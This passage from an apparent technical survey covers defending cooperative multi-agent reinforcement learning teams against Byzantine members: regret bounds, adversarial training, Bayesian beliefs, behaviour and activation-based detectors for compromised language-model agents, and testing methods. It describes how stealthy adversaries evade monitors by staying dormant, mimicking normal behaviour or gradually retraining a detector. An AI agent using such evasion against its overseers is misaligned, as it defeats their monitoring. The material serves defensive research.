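| Left door | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right door | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Robot 2 keeps clear in every episode, so the team always scores 1, whichever game it is in and whichever door robot 1 takes, and its observations are identical in the two games.

In both games, the best guarantee is 1, so the return regret is zero. Suppose robot 1 takes the left door with probability $p$ in some episode. Its guaranteed score is $p$ in the first game and $1-p$ in the second, so its security regret is $1-p$ in the first and $p$ in the second. These add up to 1 in every episode and to $K$ over $K$ episodes, so the expected regret is at least $K/2$ in at least one of the games. After 1,000 episodes, a robot that always goes left has no regret in the first game and a regret of 1,000 in the second, while a robot that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 500 in both.

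No algorithm can avoid this, because the observations don't contain the information it would need. But the theorem doesn't make security impossible to learn in every case. An attacker that always makes the most harmful move available is easier to learn to guard against than a dormant one. If robot 2 behaved this way, the response gap would be zero and the team's results would show how vulnerable each policy was.

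A fixed attacker policy doesn't help either. In this example, Robot 2's policy never changes, yet the response gap can grow in every episode. Conversely, an attacker may switch tactics constantly and leave no response gap, provided that each tactic is the worst possible one for the policy it is used against.

### What a learner can still guarantee

Sun and Wang also design a learning algorithm for this setting. It doesn't try to work out who is compromised or what they did. Instead, it predicts the rewards and states that the team will observe, and looks for policies whose return it can guarantee. It builds on a general framework for robust decisions by Appel and Kosoy. Each episode goes roughly as follows:

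1. For every policy the team might follow, the algorithm predicts the probabilities of the rewards and next states.
2. It keeps a set of candidate descriptions of the game. Each candidate recommends one joint action for every state and step, and specifies a return that this action guarantees. It makes no claim about other actions. The algorithm drops a candidate once its total disagreement with past predictions becomes too large.
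3. It chooses probabilities for the team's policies so that, for each remaining candidate, either the predicted return comes close to what the candidate promises, or playing those policies is likely to expose a conflict with that candidate.
4. It draws a policy from these probabilities, plays the episode, and uses the observed rewards and states to improve its predictions.

With high probability, the algorithm never drops the candidate that corresponds to the true best guarantee. The team therefore either earns about as much as that guarantee or learns something that narrows the search.

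A candidate has to estimate what each next state is worth. Sun and Wang's main technical improvement is to use one list of these estimates for each step, shared by all the states the team might be coming from, instead of checking the predictions separately for each of those states. This lowers the bound on regret by a factor of $\sqrt S$, which is ten for a game with 100 states.

With $L$ steps, $S$ states and $M$ joint actions, the expected return regret is at most about $L^2S\sqrt{MK}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, however the compromised members behave. The expected security regret is at most the same amount plus the expected response gap. If the attackers always respond in the most damaging way, the gap is zero and the average security regret per episode falls towards zero. Tian and colleagues had earlier proved a bound for opponents with hidden actions that grows as $K^{2/3}$ instead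 of $\sqrt K$.

These guarantees concern long-run growth and don't help much at a practical scale. In a game with one step, one state and two robots with two actions each, Sun and Wang's full formula gives a bound below the maximum possible loss only after about 5.1 million episodes. For the five-robot grid with 20-step episodes, it would take about $2\times 10^{28}$ episodes. The algorithm may do much better than its proven bound. Sun and Wang also assume that some method can carry out step 3 almost exactly, but they don't show that any efficient method can.

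The bound on return regret also applies to the total across episodes. Suppose a team earned 10 in each of 100 episodes, when the best guaranteed return was 4 per episode. It would have a surplus of 600, so it could earn nothing for the next 150 episodes and still have zero return regret. An attacker that stays dormant until late in learning could therefore do considerable damage without violating the bound.

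### If every robot published its policy

If every robot had to publish its policy before each episode, robot 1 would no longer need 265 visits to find out how often robot 5 enters the doorway. If the teammate in the example planned to obstruct, the agent could switch to option B at once instead of losing 36 points while it corrected its estimate. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit could be even larger against opponents with a memory, although the calculations might still take too long.

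But a published policy is a message, so a Byzantine robot can lie in it. Liu and colleagues assume that the revealed policies are true. If robot 5 announces 50% and acts at 60%, its teammates must again count its visits, though they at least have a definite figure to test, which they lack when it publishes nothing. They would still need to know the private rewards to judge whether the announced policy was cooperative.

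Knowing an opponent's current policy also doesn't tell the team what its future policies will be. An opponent that retaliates for earlier actions might truthfully publish that it will obstruct the team in this episode, without revealing what the team could have done earlier to make it help. The team would need to know the opponent's whole rule for responding to the team's actions.

In Sun and Wang's two-door example, publishing the robots' policies would not help. Robot 2 has the same policy in both games, which is to always keep clear. Robot 1 needs to know which door robot 2 can block, but that is a fact about the environment, and even an honest description of robot 2's current behaviour would not include it.

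Knowing the policies also doesn't let the team avoid all harm. In the choice between options A and B, the team still loses 6 points to an obstructive teammate even if the agent knows what that teammate will do. Recovering any of those points would require restricting what the teammate can do or making the task depend on it less.

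## Defending against harmful actions

A team that can't stop a teammate from obstructing it can still limit its losses. In the choice between options A and B, this means recognising when to settle for the 4 points from B. The main approaches differ in how much the team has to learn about its members. Training for the worst case requires no information about who is malicious, acting on a belief requires an estimate of how likely each teammate is to be an adversary, and detection requires a detailed model of how each teammate normally behaves.

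### Training for the worst case

The designer trains the team in a simulation in which some members already work against it. A typical training loop looks like this:

1. Choose which members to replace in this episode, if any.
2. Run the episode. The replaced members take the adversary's actions, and the others follow their current policies.
3. Adjust the cooperative agents' policies to raise the team's return.
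4. Adjust the adversary's policy to lower it. Some methods skip this step and have the replaced members take whichever action the team's own estimates rate worst.
5. Repeat until the team stops improving, then freeze its policies.

Ordinary learning algorithms can handle step 3. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang et al., 2026) proves that a policy's value under a given attack equals its value in an attacker-free task with suitably altered observations, rewards and transition probabilities. This is the earlier idea of treating the adversary as part of the environment. The equivalence holds for a fixed attack, but step 4 keeps changing the attack.

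After training, each robot follows its policy. Like Sun and Wang's learner, the team never identifies the compromised members. But the training loop needs a simulator and a trainer that assigns the adversary's role. It therefore prepares a team for attacks during deployment, and doesn't help when a real adversary takes part in training, as one does in the consensus-based method.

The simplest version replaces one member at a time, which leaves the team vulnerable to attacks that also target the teammates that respond to help. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* therefore trains the team against attacks whose targets change. The method attacks one agent at random, estimates which others would change their behaviour most in response, and attacks those over the next few steps. A separate network predicts how much an attack starting at each moment would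 harm the team, so that training concentrates on the most damaging moments.

Lee and colleagues instead repeatedly split the team into two groups and disrupt the coordination between them. Their attack blanks out the parts of one group's observations that reveal most about the other group's actions, and alters the first group's actions so that they depend as little as possible on the other group's. The agents practise working with teammates they can't see or rely on. Lee and colleagues report better results than earlier robust methods under a range of attacks and when some agents are missing.

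A designer can also train the team against a population of adversaries. Savcı compared this with simpler options in the game where six agents share one unit of a resource at each step. After training, a new selfish agent learned to exploit each team, and Savcı measured its success with a ratio, where a value near 1 means it gained little advantage. The ratio was between 1.8 and 2.2 for teams trained against an adversary that didn't learn, and about 1.2 to 1.5 for teams trained against learning adversaries, whether they had faced one, four or a league of them.

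In this game, whether the adversary learned mattered more than the number of adversaries. Savcı also trained a team of six with up to four selfish agents. A lone selfish agent was then the hardest to resist, with ratios of 1.13 to 1.60, because a larger group leaves fewer cooperative agents to exploit. This may not hold for sabotage, where each extra attacker can add to the damage.

### The price of caution

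How cautious a team becomes depends on how often it meets an adversary in training. Suppose the agent choosing between A and B trains with a teammate that obstructs in half of the episodes, and the agent can't tell which episodes those are when it chooses. Option A then earns 5 on average and B earns 4, so the agent learns to choose A. A real adversary will then reduce its return to 0. If the teammate obstructs in 70% of the training episodes, the agent learns to choose B and gives up 6 points every time its teammate is honest.

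Choosing the replaced member at random during training can leave the agent dependent on a single teammate. Suppose the agent has four teammates, but option A depends on the help of only one. Even if every training episode contains an adversary, that teammate is the adversary in only a quarter of them. Option A still earns 7.5 on average, so the agent learns to choose it even though that teammate can make it fail.

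After retraining against attackers, Peng and colleagues' StarCraft team won far fewer battles when nobody attacked it. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) found no such drop. It tested four agents on an eight-by-eight grid under 21 attack settings that altered what the agents observed. The table shows the success rates.

| Training | No attack | Worst attack setting |
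| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 95.8% | 2.5% |
| Against attacks | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Against attacks, with an added smoothing term | 95.0% | 77.5% |

The type of attack probably explains much of the difference. When an attacker alters an agent's observations, the right route across the grid stays the same, so the agent mainly has to learn not to be misled. But a teammate's obstruction may change which action is right. The path-finding results therefore don't show that a team can prepare for harmful actions without losing performance.

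Sabotage during training can also stop the team from learning at all. Lauffer and colleagues describe two recent attempts to fix this. One mixes situations from normal play with those from play against the adversary, and the other restricts the adversary to behaviour produced by a generative model. Both aim to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. The second is risky when the partner is malicious, because a real saboteur can behave in ways the model would never produce.

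More generally, training prepares the team only for attacks resembling those it trained on. Li, Mao and colleagues found that robustness to one kind of disturbance often failed to carry over to others. They also found that ordinary training settings influenced the results more than the choice of learning algorithm did in 9 of their 18 tasks. Better settings, such as stopping training early and letting the critic learn faster, raised robustness by 35% on average for standard methods and by 66% for methods already designed to be robust. Designers of a new form of adversarial training should therefore show that it beats a well-tuned standard method before they credit the adversary for the improvement.

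### Acting on a belief about who is malicious

A team could avoid some of this caution by choosing A while its teammate seems honest and B once it seems malicious. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) developed a method for doing this in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. In a Bayesian game, players are uncertain about one another's characteristics, called types. Here, each agent's type is either cooperative or adversarial, and it is set at the start of an episode and stays fixed throughout. At most one agent is an adversary. The adversary's policy replaces that agent's actions with its own, and the agent's teammates don't see its type.

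Each cooperative agent starts with a belief about its teammates' types and updates it from what it observes. Write $b$ for the probability that a certain teammate is an adversary. After seeing the teammate act, the agent applies Bayes' rule to get the new belief $b'$:

$$\frac{b'}{1-b'}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{P(\text{action}\mid\text{adversary})}{P(\text{action}\mid\text{cooperative})}$$

The last fraction is large when an adversary would be much more likely to act this way than a cooperative agent.

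The agent should choose A over B only if the chance that its teammate obstructs is below 60%. Suppose 10% of teammates are adversaries. An adversary obstructs 90% of the time, and a cooperative teammate does so 20% of the time, by accident or while exploring.

| What the agent has seen | Belief that the teammate is an adversary | Chance that it obstructs next | Average return from A | Better choice |
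| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 10% | 27% | 7.3 | A |
| One obstruction | 33% | 43% | 5.7 | A |
| Two obstructions | 69% | 68% | 3.2 | B |
| Two obstructions, then help | 22% | 35% | 6.5 | A |

The agent switches to B after two obstructions. The agent in the earlier example, which updated a running average of its returns, needed nine. But an honest teammate will obstruct the first two attempts 4% of the time, and the agent will then wrongly distrust it.

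The calculation depends on its assumptions about the adversary. An adversary that knows the agent's figures can obstruct whenever the agent's belief leads it to choose A and help whenever it will choose B. If the agent sees this help, it regains some trust and returns to A. In the long run, the agent chooses A 58% of the time, earning nothing, and B 42% of the time, earning 4 points each time. It averages 1.7 points, less than half of what it would earn by always choosing B.

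Li, Guo and colleagues address this by looking for an equilibrium, in which neither the team nor the adversary can do better by changing its policy alone. The team's policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ lists the agents' types, $H$ is the history an agent has observed, $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's policy, and $V_\theta(s)$ is the team's expected return from state $s$. The formula assumes the most harmful behaviour for each possible adversary and weights each possibility by its probability given the history. Li, Guo and colleagues interpret earlier worst-case methods as using the starting probabilities $p(\theta)$ throughout, and so guarding against every teammate equally even after one has clearly shown itself hostile.

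In equilibrium, the team may have to randomise its actions because it and the adversary act at the same time. Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, as time passes, the policy that uses beliefs does at least as well against the worst adversary as one that uses only the starting probabilities. Their proof relies on the beliefs eventually converging to the true types, but real episodes may end long before that happens. An adversary that behaves exactly like a cooperative agent provides no evidence of its type, although it does no harm until it changes its behaviour.

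Bayes' rule also requires each agent to know how its teammates would act if they were cooperative, but a deployed agent doesn't have their policies. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the belief directly from the history. During training, the designer knows who is playing the adversary and can correct the network's estimates. They also make the adversary learn faster than the team, so that each cooperative policy trains against an adversary that has nearly finished adapting to it. Under certain conditions, this procedure converges to the equilibrium with probability one, but the proof does not cover the large neural networks that practical tasks require.

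### How well the beliefs worked

The 2023 experiments covered a simple matrix game, a food-collecting task with four agents, and a StarCraft battle of four units against three. Li, Guo and colleagues froze each team's policies and trained an adversary to control each of its members in turn. In StarCraft, losing one unit to the adversary effectively made the battle three against three.

In all three tasks, the method came close to the highest return possible under attack and performed about as well as a team that knew the true types. Without an attack, it performed about as well as a standard cooperative method. In StarCraft, two damaged units on a team trained without beliefs retreated when the adversary advanced, apparently taking the advance as help. The enemy then destroyed a third, weaker unit that their retreat had left exposed. The team that used beliefs concentrated its fire on one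 enemy at a time and moved healthier units forward to protect damaged ones.

The team matched one that knew the types, which suggests that identifying the adversary wasn't the main difficulty in these tasks. An adversary trained only to do harm may soon reveal itself. The tests provide less evidence about one that behaves well for most of an episode, and none about two adversaries that cover for each other.

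Li, Guo and colleagues also tested disturbances that the team hadn't trained for, including random actions and altered observations. Averaged over all the disturbances, their method's return was about 6% higher than the other methods' in the two simpler tasks and 25% higher in StarCraft. A rival method trained against altered observations failed against harmful actions, but training against harmful actions did not leave teams failing against altered observations. An agent with false observations can hurt its teammates only through its actions, so a team prepared for one member's worst actions is also partly prepared for that member being deceived.

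### Predicting what each teammate will do

Robot 1 needed about 265 visits to a single state to detect a saboteur by counting the saboteur's actions. A neural network needs far fewer visits per state because it can apply what it learned in similar states.

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first train a team and freeze its policies. Each agent then trains one network per teammate, which predicts the teammate's next action from the agent's own observations. After each step, the agent scores the action its teammate actually took:

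$$z_t=\log\frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)}$$

Here $p_t(a)$ is the predicted probability of action $a$, and $a_t$ is the action taken. Suppose the network gives a 70% chance of going left, 28% of going straight on and 2% of going right. Going left scores 0, going straight on scores −0.9 and going right scores −3.6. If the network gives all the actions the same probability, each scores 0, so the score doesn't penalize a teammate for being hard to predict. The agent averages the scores over multiple steps and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold.

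Lowering the threshold avoids false alarms but misses more attacks. Kazari and colleagues therefore report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises performance over all thresholds. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked episode looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Against an adversary trained to minimise the team's reward, the AUC was 1 in two StarCraft battles, 0.980 in a predator-and-prey task and 0.979 in a food-collecting task. In the larger StarCraft battle, where episodes lasted up to 150 steps, detection took fewer than 10 steps on average with almost no false alarms.

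Behaviour close to normal is harder to detect, so Kazari and colleagues tested the detector against adversaries trained with knowledge of it and penalised for unusual actions. In most tasks, these adversaries became harder to detect only by doing less harm. In the food-collecting task, however, one did as much harm as the unrestricted adversary while the detector caught it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents' observations may have had too little in common for them to predict one another, or that the task may have required such precise cooperation that a slight change was enough to ruin it.

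### Continuous actions and small deviations

The 2023 method needs a probability for each possible action, which is impractical when an action consists of several continuous quantities, such as the forces on a robot's joints. In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025), the network instead predicts the average action, how much each component varies, and how the components vary together. The score is minus half the squared distance between the actual action and the predicted average, measured relative to the predicted variation.

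If the predictions are accurate, an action with $d$ components has an average score of $-d/2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$ in every state. The agent can therefore add up unusual scores even as the situation changes:

$$c_t=\max\left\{0,\ c_{t-1}+\frac{-d/2-z_t}{\sqrt{d/2}}-w\right\}$$

The constant $w$ makes the total fall back towards 0 while the teammate behaves normally. With four components and $w=0.5$, the average score is −2, and a score of −6 adds 2.3 to the total. The agent raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. It keeps a second total for scores that are too high, which can reveal a teammate whose behaviour is suspiciously close to the prediction at every step.

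The table gives the team's average reward in four tasks, with the detector's AUC in brackets. During training, the stealthy adversary received a penalty for unusual scores.

| Task | No attack | Most harmful attack | Random actions | Small changes to actions | Stealthy adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking robots carry a package | −12.7 | −107.6 (0.996) | −75.6 (0.995) | −42.7 (0.674) | −89.6 (0.954) |
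| Three predators chase a prey | 101.8 | 64.9 (0.993) | 68.1 (0.843) | 90.4 (0.653) | 69.2 (0.968) |
| Four predators, one of them a leader | 37.6 | 26.7 (0.995) | 30.4 (0.677) | 34.7 (0.884) | 30.1 (0.912) |
| Ten pistons move a ball | 228.6 | 83.1 (0.999) | 202.1 (0.997) | 215.1 (0.581) | 139.3 (0.876) |

The most harmful attacks were easy to detect, usually within five steps at a very low false-alarm rate. Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited effects could partly escape detection, but their figures don't fully support this. In the task with four predators, random actions caused about two thirds as much loss as the most harmful attack, yet the detector's AUC was only 0.677. Small changes to a walking robot's actions caused almost a third of the greatest loss, and the AUC was 0.674.

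Detection also depends on how an agent combines scores over time. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) describes a robot that a similar detector correctly flagged at the start of a task. The robot then took a series of normal actions, which raised its average score until the detector classified it as normal again. A running total with an alarm that stays on once triggered would avoid this mistake, but false alarms would also stay on.

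These detectors rely on honest data from a team whose policies no longer change. They could provide the monitoring that Figura and colleagues suggested for Byzantine agents, but only after the team has finished training. While the team is still learning, a predictor would have to keep up with every honest policy as it changed, and a malicious member could gradually train it to accept bad behaviour.

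### Reading a language model's internal activity

If the agents are built on language models, a defender can also examine their activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. These can reveal a change in a model's reasoning before its output looks unusual. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to find agents that an attacker has compromised through hidden instructions, false tool outputs or false memories.

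The AcMAS method first records agents' activations while nobody is attacking them. It scales each activation vector to the same length and averages the vectors into one normal pattern. Later, it compares each agent's activations with this pattern and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. Between 50 and 100 normal examples are enough to build the pattern, and the check adds about 0.2% to an agent's response time.

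In tests on five datasets, AcMAS averaged an F1 score of 0.94 when the agents worked in rounds and 0.93 when each worked at its own pace. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of compromised agents that the method detects. A method that analyses the messages between agents scored 0.72 when the agents worked in rounds and much lower when each worked at its own pace.

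AcMAS wrongly flagged between 4% and 7% of honest agents. At 5%, a team of 80 honest agents would produce about four false alarms per round. Xu and colleagues do not establish how well the method would work against an attacker that shifts an agent's activations gradually.

The more basic limitation is that the operator must be able to read each model's activations, which is possible for openly available models running on its own machines. Separate teammates rarely have such access to one another, especially if different owners run them or they use a commercial model over the internet. A malicious owner that agreed to share activations could also send false ones. AcMAS is therefore better suited to finding honest agents that an outsider has hijacked than to checking a teammate that was malicious from the start.

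### What an alarm is worth

When adversaries are rare, most of the teammates a detector flags can be honest. Suppose 1% of teammates are adversaries, and a detector flags 95% of adversaries and 5% of honest agents. Among 10,000 teammates, it would flag 95 of the 100 adversaries and 495 of the 9,900 honest agents, so only 16% of flagged teammates would be adversaries. If adversaries always obstruct and honest teammates always help, the agent should still choose option A after a teammate is flagged, because the 16% chance of obstruction is well below 60%.

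A second, independent alarm would raise the probability to 78%, and the agent should then choose B. But repeated alarms about the same teammate often aren't independent. For example, an honest robot with a damaged wheel may look suspicious at every step.

The team also has to decide which alarms to trust. In both of Kazari and colleagues' studies, a single agent's alarm counted as a detection. All the agents raising alarms were honest, but a Byzantine agent could falsely accuse any teammate. A team that expects up to H Byzantine agents should therefore require at least H + 1 accusers, so that at least one of them is honest. This works only if enough honest agents can observe each teammate, and it may delay the response.

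### Responding to a malicious member

Once the team is confident that robot 5 is malicious, the other members can give its messages a weight of zero. This ends the harm done through messages, but it doesn't move robot 5 off robot 2's target. To end the harmful actions, someone has to switch robot 5 off, move it or take away its controls. This is often easier with software agents, because an operator can shut one down or withdraw its access to tools.

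Excluding a member can also weaken the team's other defences. If a team of five expels an honest robot by mistake, the real adversary remains in a team of four, which is too small to meet the conditions for trimming messages with H = 1.

Correctly excluding a harmful member still leaves the team without the help an honest one would provide. In the choice between A and B, the team would still get only 4 points unless an honest teammate replaced the excluded member.

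Xu and colleagues compared isolating the agents that AcMAS flagged with correcting them, in a task where five language-model agents answered questions that required several steps of research. Each agent had its own role, such as finding documents or writing the final answer. The team produced a final answer in 68% of cases when the system isolated flagged agents and in 98% when it corrected them. Attacks succeeded 15% of the time with isolation and 5% with correction. Both tests used the same detector, so the difference came from how the system responded to flagged agents.

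AcMAS corrects an agent by moving its activations towards the normal pattern and having it generate its response again. It makes a small correction to an agent just above the alarm threshold and completely replaces an extreme agent's activations with the pattern. The 98% figure counts any final answer, correct or not, but Xu and colleagues report that correction also restored nearly all of the team's performance on tasks with known answers.

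Correction requires even more access than detection, because the operator has to change the model's activations as well as read them. A team of separately owned robots can't do this to robot 5. The team can instead prepare to work without robot 5, for example by training on some episodes with missing members.

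## Testing a defence against both kinds of attack

A designer who has given the robots a message filter and trained them to cope with obstruction still has to test whether the two defences work together. Separate tests can miss the damage an adversary does by combining lies with harmful actions.

### Four conditions

The tester runs the team under four conditions, which differ only in what one member does. In an example with invented numbers, the team's average returns are as follows:

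| | Cooperative actions | Harmful actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest messages | 10 | 4 |
| False messages | 9 | 1 |

False messages alone lower the team's performance by 1, and harmful actions alone lower it by 6. An adversary that does both lowers it by 9, so combining the attacks does 2 more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

This could happen if the team can work either on the open floor or in a narrow corridor. On the open floor, the team earns a reward of 10 if robot 5 cooperates and 4 if it obstructs. In the corridor, the reward is 9 or 1, because the other robots can't get around an obstructing robot. With honest messages, the team stays on the open floor. Robot 5's false parameters make the critics overrate the corridor, so the team moves there. That move alone lowers the reward by only 1, but it raises the damage robot 5 can do by obstructing from 6 to 8. A tester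 who tried only false messages would probably conclude that the filter was good enough.

The combined damage can also be smaller than the sum of the damage from each attack alone. Suppose the return starts at 10 and can't fall below 0. If false messages alone reduce it to 5 and harmful actions alone reduce it to 1, the separate losses add up to 14, but the joint loss can't exceed 10. Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, call this a saturation effect, in which a very destructive attack leaves little for a second one to destroy. The tester should therefore repeat the comparison with weaker attacks.

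### Keeping the conditions separate

In the condition with only false messages, robot 5 has to act as an honest robot would. But its lies mislead its neighbours, and it would normally use their messages to improve its own policy, so its actions could get worse too. The tester can avoid this by giving robot 5 the policy it learned in the run without an attack.

In the condition with only harmful actions, robot 5 has to send the parameters that an honest robot would compute from the same observations and its assigned reward. Silencing it instead would not be equivalent, because its teammates would lose true information.

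When robot 5 both lies to its teammates and acts against them, it should learn its messages and actions together. An attacker that can only send messages has little reason to promote the corridor, since doing so lowers the team's reward by just 1. Training the message and action attacks separately and then joining them could therefore miss the most damaging combination.

The tester also needs to run all four conditions without the defence. If false messages lower the undefended team's score by 1.2 and the defended team's by 1, the filter has hardly helped, and the attack may be too weak to test it.

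When the adversary takes harmful actions, some of the loss may be unavoidable, so the tester needs a further comparison. The tester can train a reference team that knows which member is the adversary, as Li, Guo and colleagues did in their work on beliefs. If that team earns 5 against the same actions and the defended team earns 4, the defended team is only 1 below a return known to be achievable.

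Average returns can also hide rare but severe failures. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, count an episode as a failure if its return falls below a threshold based on ordinary runs, either the mean minus two standard deviations or a low quantile. Suppose ordinary returns have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so the first threshold is 8. An average of 9 under attack could then come from every episode returning about 9, with no failures, or from one episode in ten returning 0 and the rest returning 10.

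Teams sometimes fail with no attacker present, and testing from random starting positions may not reveal these failures. Agents that share a reward should roughly agree on the best achievable return, so Gross and colleagues look for starting positions where the agents' estimates disagree, for example 100 and 20. In most of the configurations they tested, this search found more failures than random or genetic search did. It would be less useful for testing the consensus-based method, which makes the critics' estimates agree even when they are wrong.

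### How a weak defence can pass

A defence can pass a test easily if the agents barely need one another. The robots in the 2021 grid experiment affected one another only through collisions, so harmful actions could do little damage even to an undefended team. A better task requires joint decisions. In StarCraft, as *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out, units often concentrate their fire on the weakest enemy, so they have to agree on which enemy that is.

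The tester can check for dependence by making one member of an undefended team obstruct the others and, in a separate run, cutting off communication. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's tests of cooperative teams, the average return was 67.1 with communication and 63.2 without it when the agents had to cover a floor, and 29.1 with it and 22.4 without it when they had to reach assigned cells. Lies can do harm even when losing communication makes little difference. In the floor-covering task, a selfish agent's messages lowered its teammates' return by 13, more than three times the loss from having no communication.

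**Attacks designed for a different defence** can also make a weak defence look strong. For example, an attack on plain averaging may send enormous values, which a trimmed mean discards. The tester should finish the defence first, then give the attacker full knowledge of it, including H, and train the attacker to minimise the cooperative agents' return. If the team is still learning, each attempt by the attacker requires a new training run for the whole team, so the tester may manage only a few. If random messages do more harm than the trained attack, the attacker needs more training.

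**The number of adversaries** should exceed H in some tests. A tester who always sets H to the true number gives the defence information it won't have when deployed. In *BARD-MARL*, for example, the detector receives the true share of compromised traffic signals, and that share determines how many signals it flags.

Suppose five robots use a trimmed mean with H = 1, and four honest ones hold the values −3, −2, −1 and 0. If the fifth sends 100, the result is −1, close to the honest mean of −1.5. If the robot holding 0 also starts sending 100, the result jumps to 32.3. No theorem guarantees protection against two attackers when H = 1, but the tester still needs to know how suddenly the defence fails.

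The adversaries' positions matter too, because Figura and colleagues' guarantee applies only when each cooperative agent has at most H Byzantine agents in its neighbourhood. In a large team, several adversaries scattered at random may leave every neighbourhood within this limit, but the same number placed around one robot would exceed it.

Adversaries that settle on one policy test only the case that the convergence theorem already covers. Tests should also include an adversary that cooperates until the team stops learning, another that alternates between helping and obstructing, and a third that reacts to what its teammates do. Averaging rewards over the whole run can be misleading. A team that earns a reward of 10 in each of the first 900 episodes and 1 in each of the last 100 averages 9.1, even though its defence has failed.

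**Too few random seeds** make the combined effect especially uncertain because its estimate depends on four averages. Suppose returns vary across training seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5. With five seeds per condition, each average has a standard error of 1.5/√5 ≈ 0.67, and the estimated combined effect has a standard error of twice that, 1.34. The 95% confidence interval around the 2 units in the example would then run from about −0.8 to 4.8, which includes zero. The tester would need about 18 seeds per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2.

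Running the same trained team for more episodes doesn't show how much the results would change if the team were trained again. Blumenkamp and Prorok's averages and standard deviations cover 100 episodes at the end of training, and the five seeds in *BARD-MARL* vary random steps inside the detector, so neither measures this variation.

**The network** may not meet the theorem's condition even if every robot has plenty of neighbours. Five robots that all hear from one another meet it for H = 1, because their network is 3-robust. If the links between robots 1 and 3 and between robots 2 and 4 fail, every robot still has at least three neighbours. But the network is no longer 3-robust, because if robots 1 and 2 form one group and robots 3 and 4 another, none of the four hears from more than two robots outside its own group.

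For five robots, a computer can check all 90 pairs of groups almost instantly. It should check every network the team may use, because the theorem requires the condition to hold at every step. The tester can also run the attack on a network that fails the condition. If the defence still works there, the attack may be too weak. However, a network can fail the condition and still be safe in practice.

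### The 2025 study of robustness and resilience

The October 2025 study by Li, Mao and colleagues covers many more disturbances and training choices than most tests of cooperative teams. It distinguishes robustness, which is how well a team performs while a disturbance continues, from resilience, which is how well it performs afterwards:

$$J^{\text{robust}}=\mathbb E_{u}\,\mathbb E_{s_0}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\ \Big|\ u\Big],\qquad J^{\text{resilience}}=\mathbb E_{u}\,\mathbb E_{s_u}\Big[\sum_{t\ge t_u}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

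Here $u$ is the disturbance, $s_0$ is a normal starting state, and $s_u$ is the state the disturbance has produced by time $t_u$. The team's policy stays fixed in both cases, and no disturbance acts during the resilience test.

In one task, two drones given altered observations reached the area around their goals but couldn't hold their positions. When they started from the states those observations had led to, but with accurate observations, they flew to their goals normally. In another task, the drones coped with extra obstacles, but when they started from a disturbed state close to the goal, they accelerated too fast, overshot and struggled to settle.

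Both measures use the team's return rather than how far it falls. A team whose return falls from 10 to 6 scores higher on robustness than one whose return stays at 5, so a tester also needs to know the return without a disturbance.

The study covers 18 tasks. In six of them, a pair of simulated robot hands manipulates objects, for example by stacking blocks. Six more involve swarms of drones, three involve traffic, and three involve controlling the voltage in power networks with 6, 22 and 38 agents. Li, Mao and colleagues trained teams with three standard algorithms and then tested them under 13 disturbances:

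- Six altered what agents observed, through random noise, a greedy attack or a learned attack, applied either to one agent or to all of them.
- Six altered agents' actions, through random, greedily harmful or learned behaviour, again for one agent or all of them.
- One changed the environment, for example by adding obstacles or raising the demand for electricity.

Each disturbance has one robustness test and one resilience test, which makes 27 settings when an undisturbed test is included. Combining these with 18 tasks, 34 sets of training choices and 5 random seeds gives 82,620 runs, which took about 230,000 GPU hours. Each team went through many settings, so there were far fewer independently trained teams than runs.

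The link between a team's undisturbed return and its robustness was strongest under mild disturbances. This link partly follows from the definitions, because when a disturbance barely changes a team's return, the team's robustness is almost the same number as its undisturbed return.

In statistical tests by Li, Mao and colleagues, robustness was less correlated between different kinds of disturbance, such as altered observations and altered actions, than between disturbances of the same kind. It was also less correlated between small disturbances of every agent and larger disturbances of one agent than within either group. The researchers describe these forms of robustness as uncorrelated, but the tests show only weaker correlations. None of the three algorithms was best overall. MADDPG, which keeps adding noise to its actions throughout training, coped better with disturbed actions, while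 MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations.

Ordinary training choices, such as the learning rate and the size of the neural networks, often mattered more than the algorithm. The study varied 15 of these choices. The table shows the average improvement over the default settings from using the best settings for each task. Li, Mao and colleagues tested ERNIE, an existing method for training robust teams, with the settings they had selected for the standard algorithms.

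| Method | Return without a disturbance | Robustness | Resilience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard algorithms | +52.6% | +34.8% | +60.3% |
| ERNIE | +89.4% | +65.8% | +83.0% |

These percentages need some caution. In its analysis of individual settings, the study measures changes relative to default training's improvement over an untrained team, so a percentage can be huge where default training achieved little. In the most sensitive task, changing one setting could change robustness by 1,123%.

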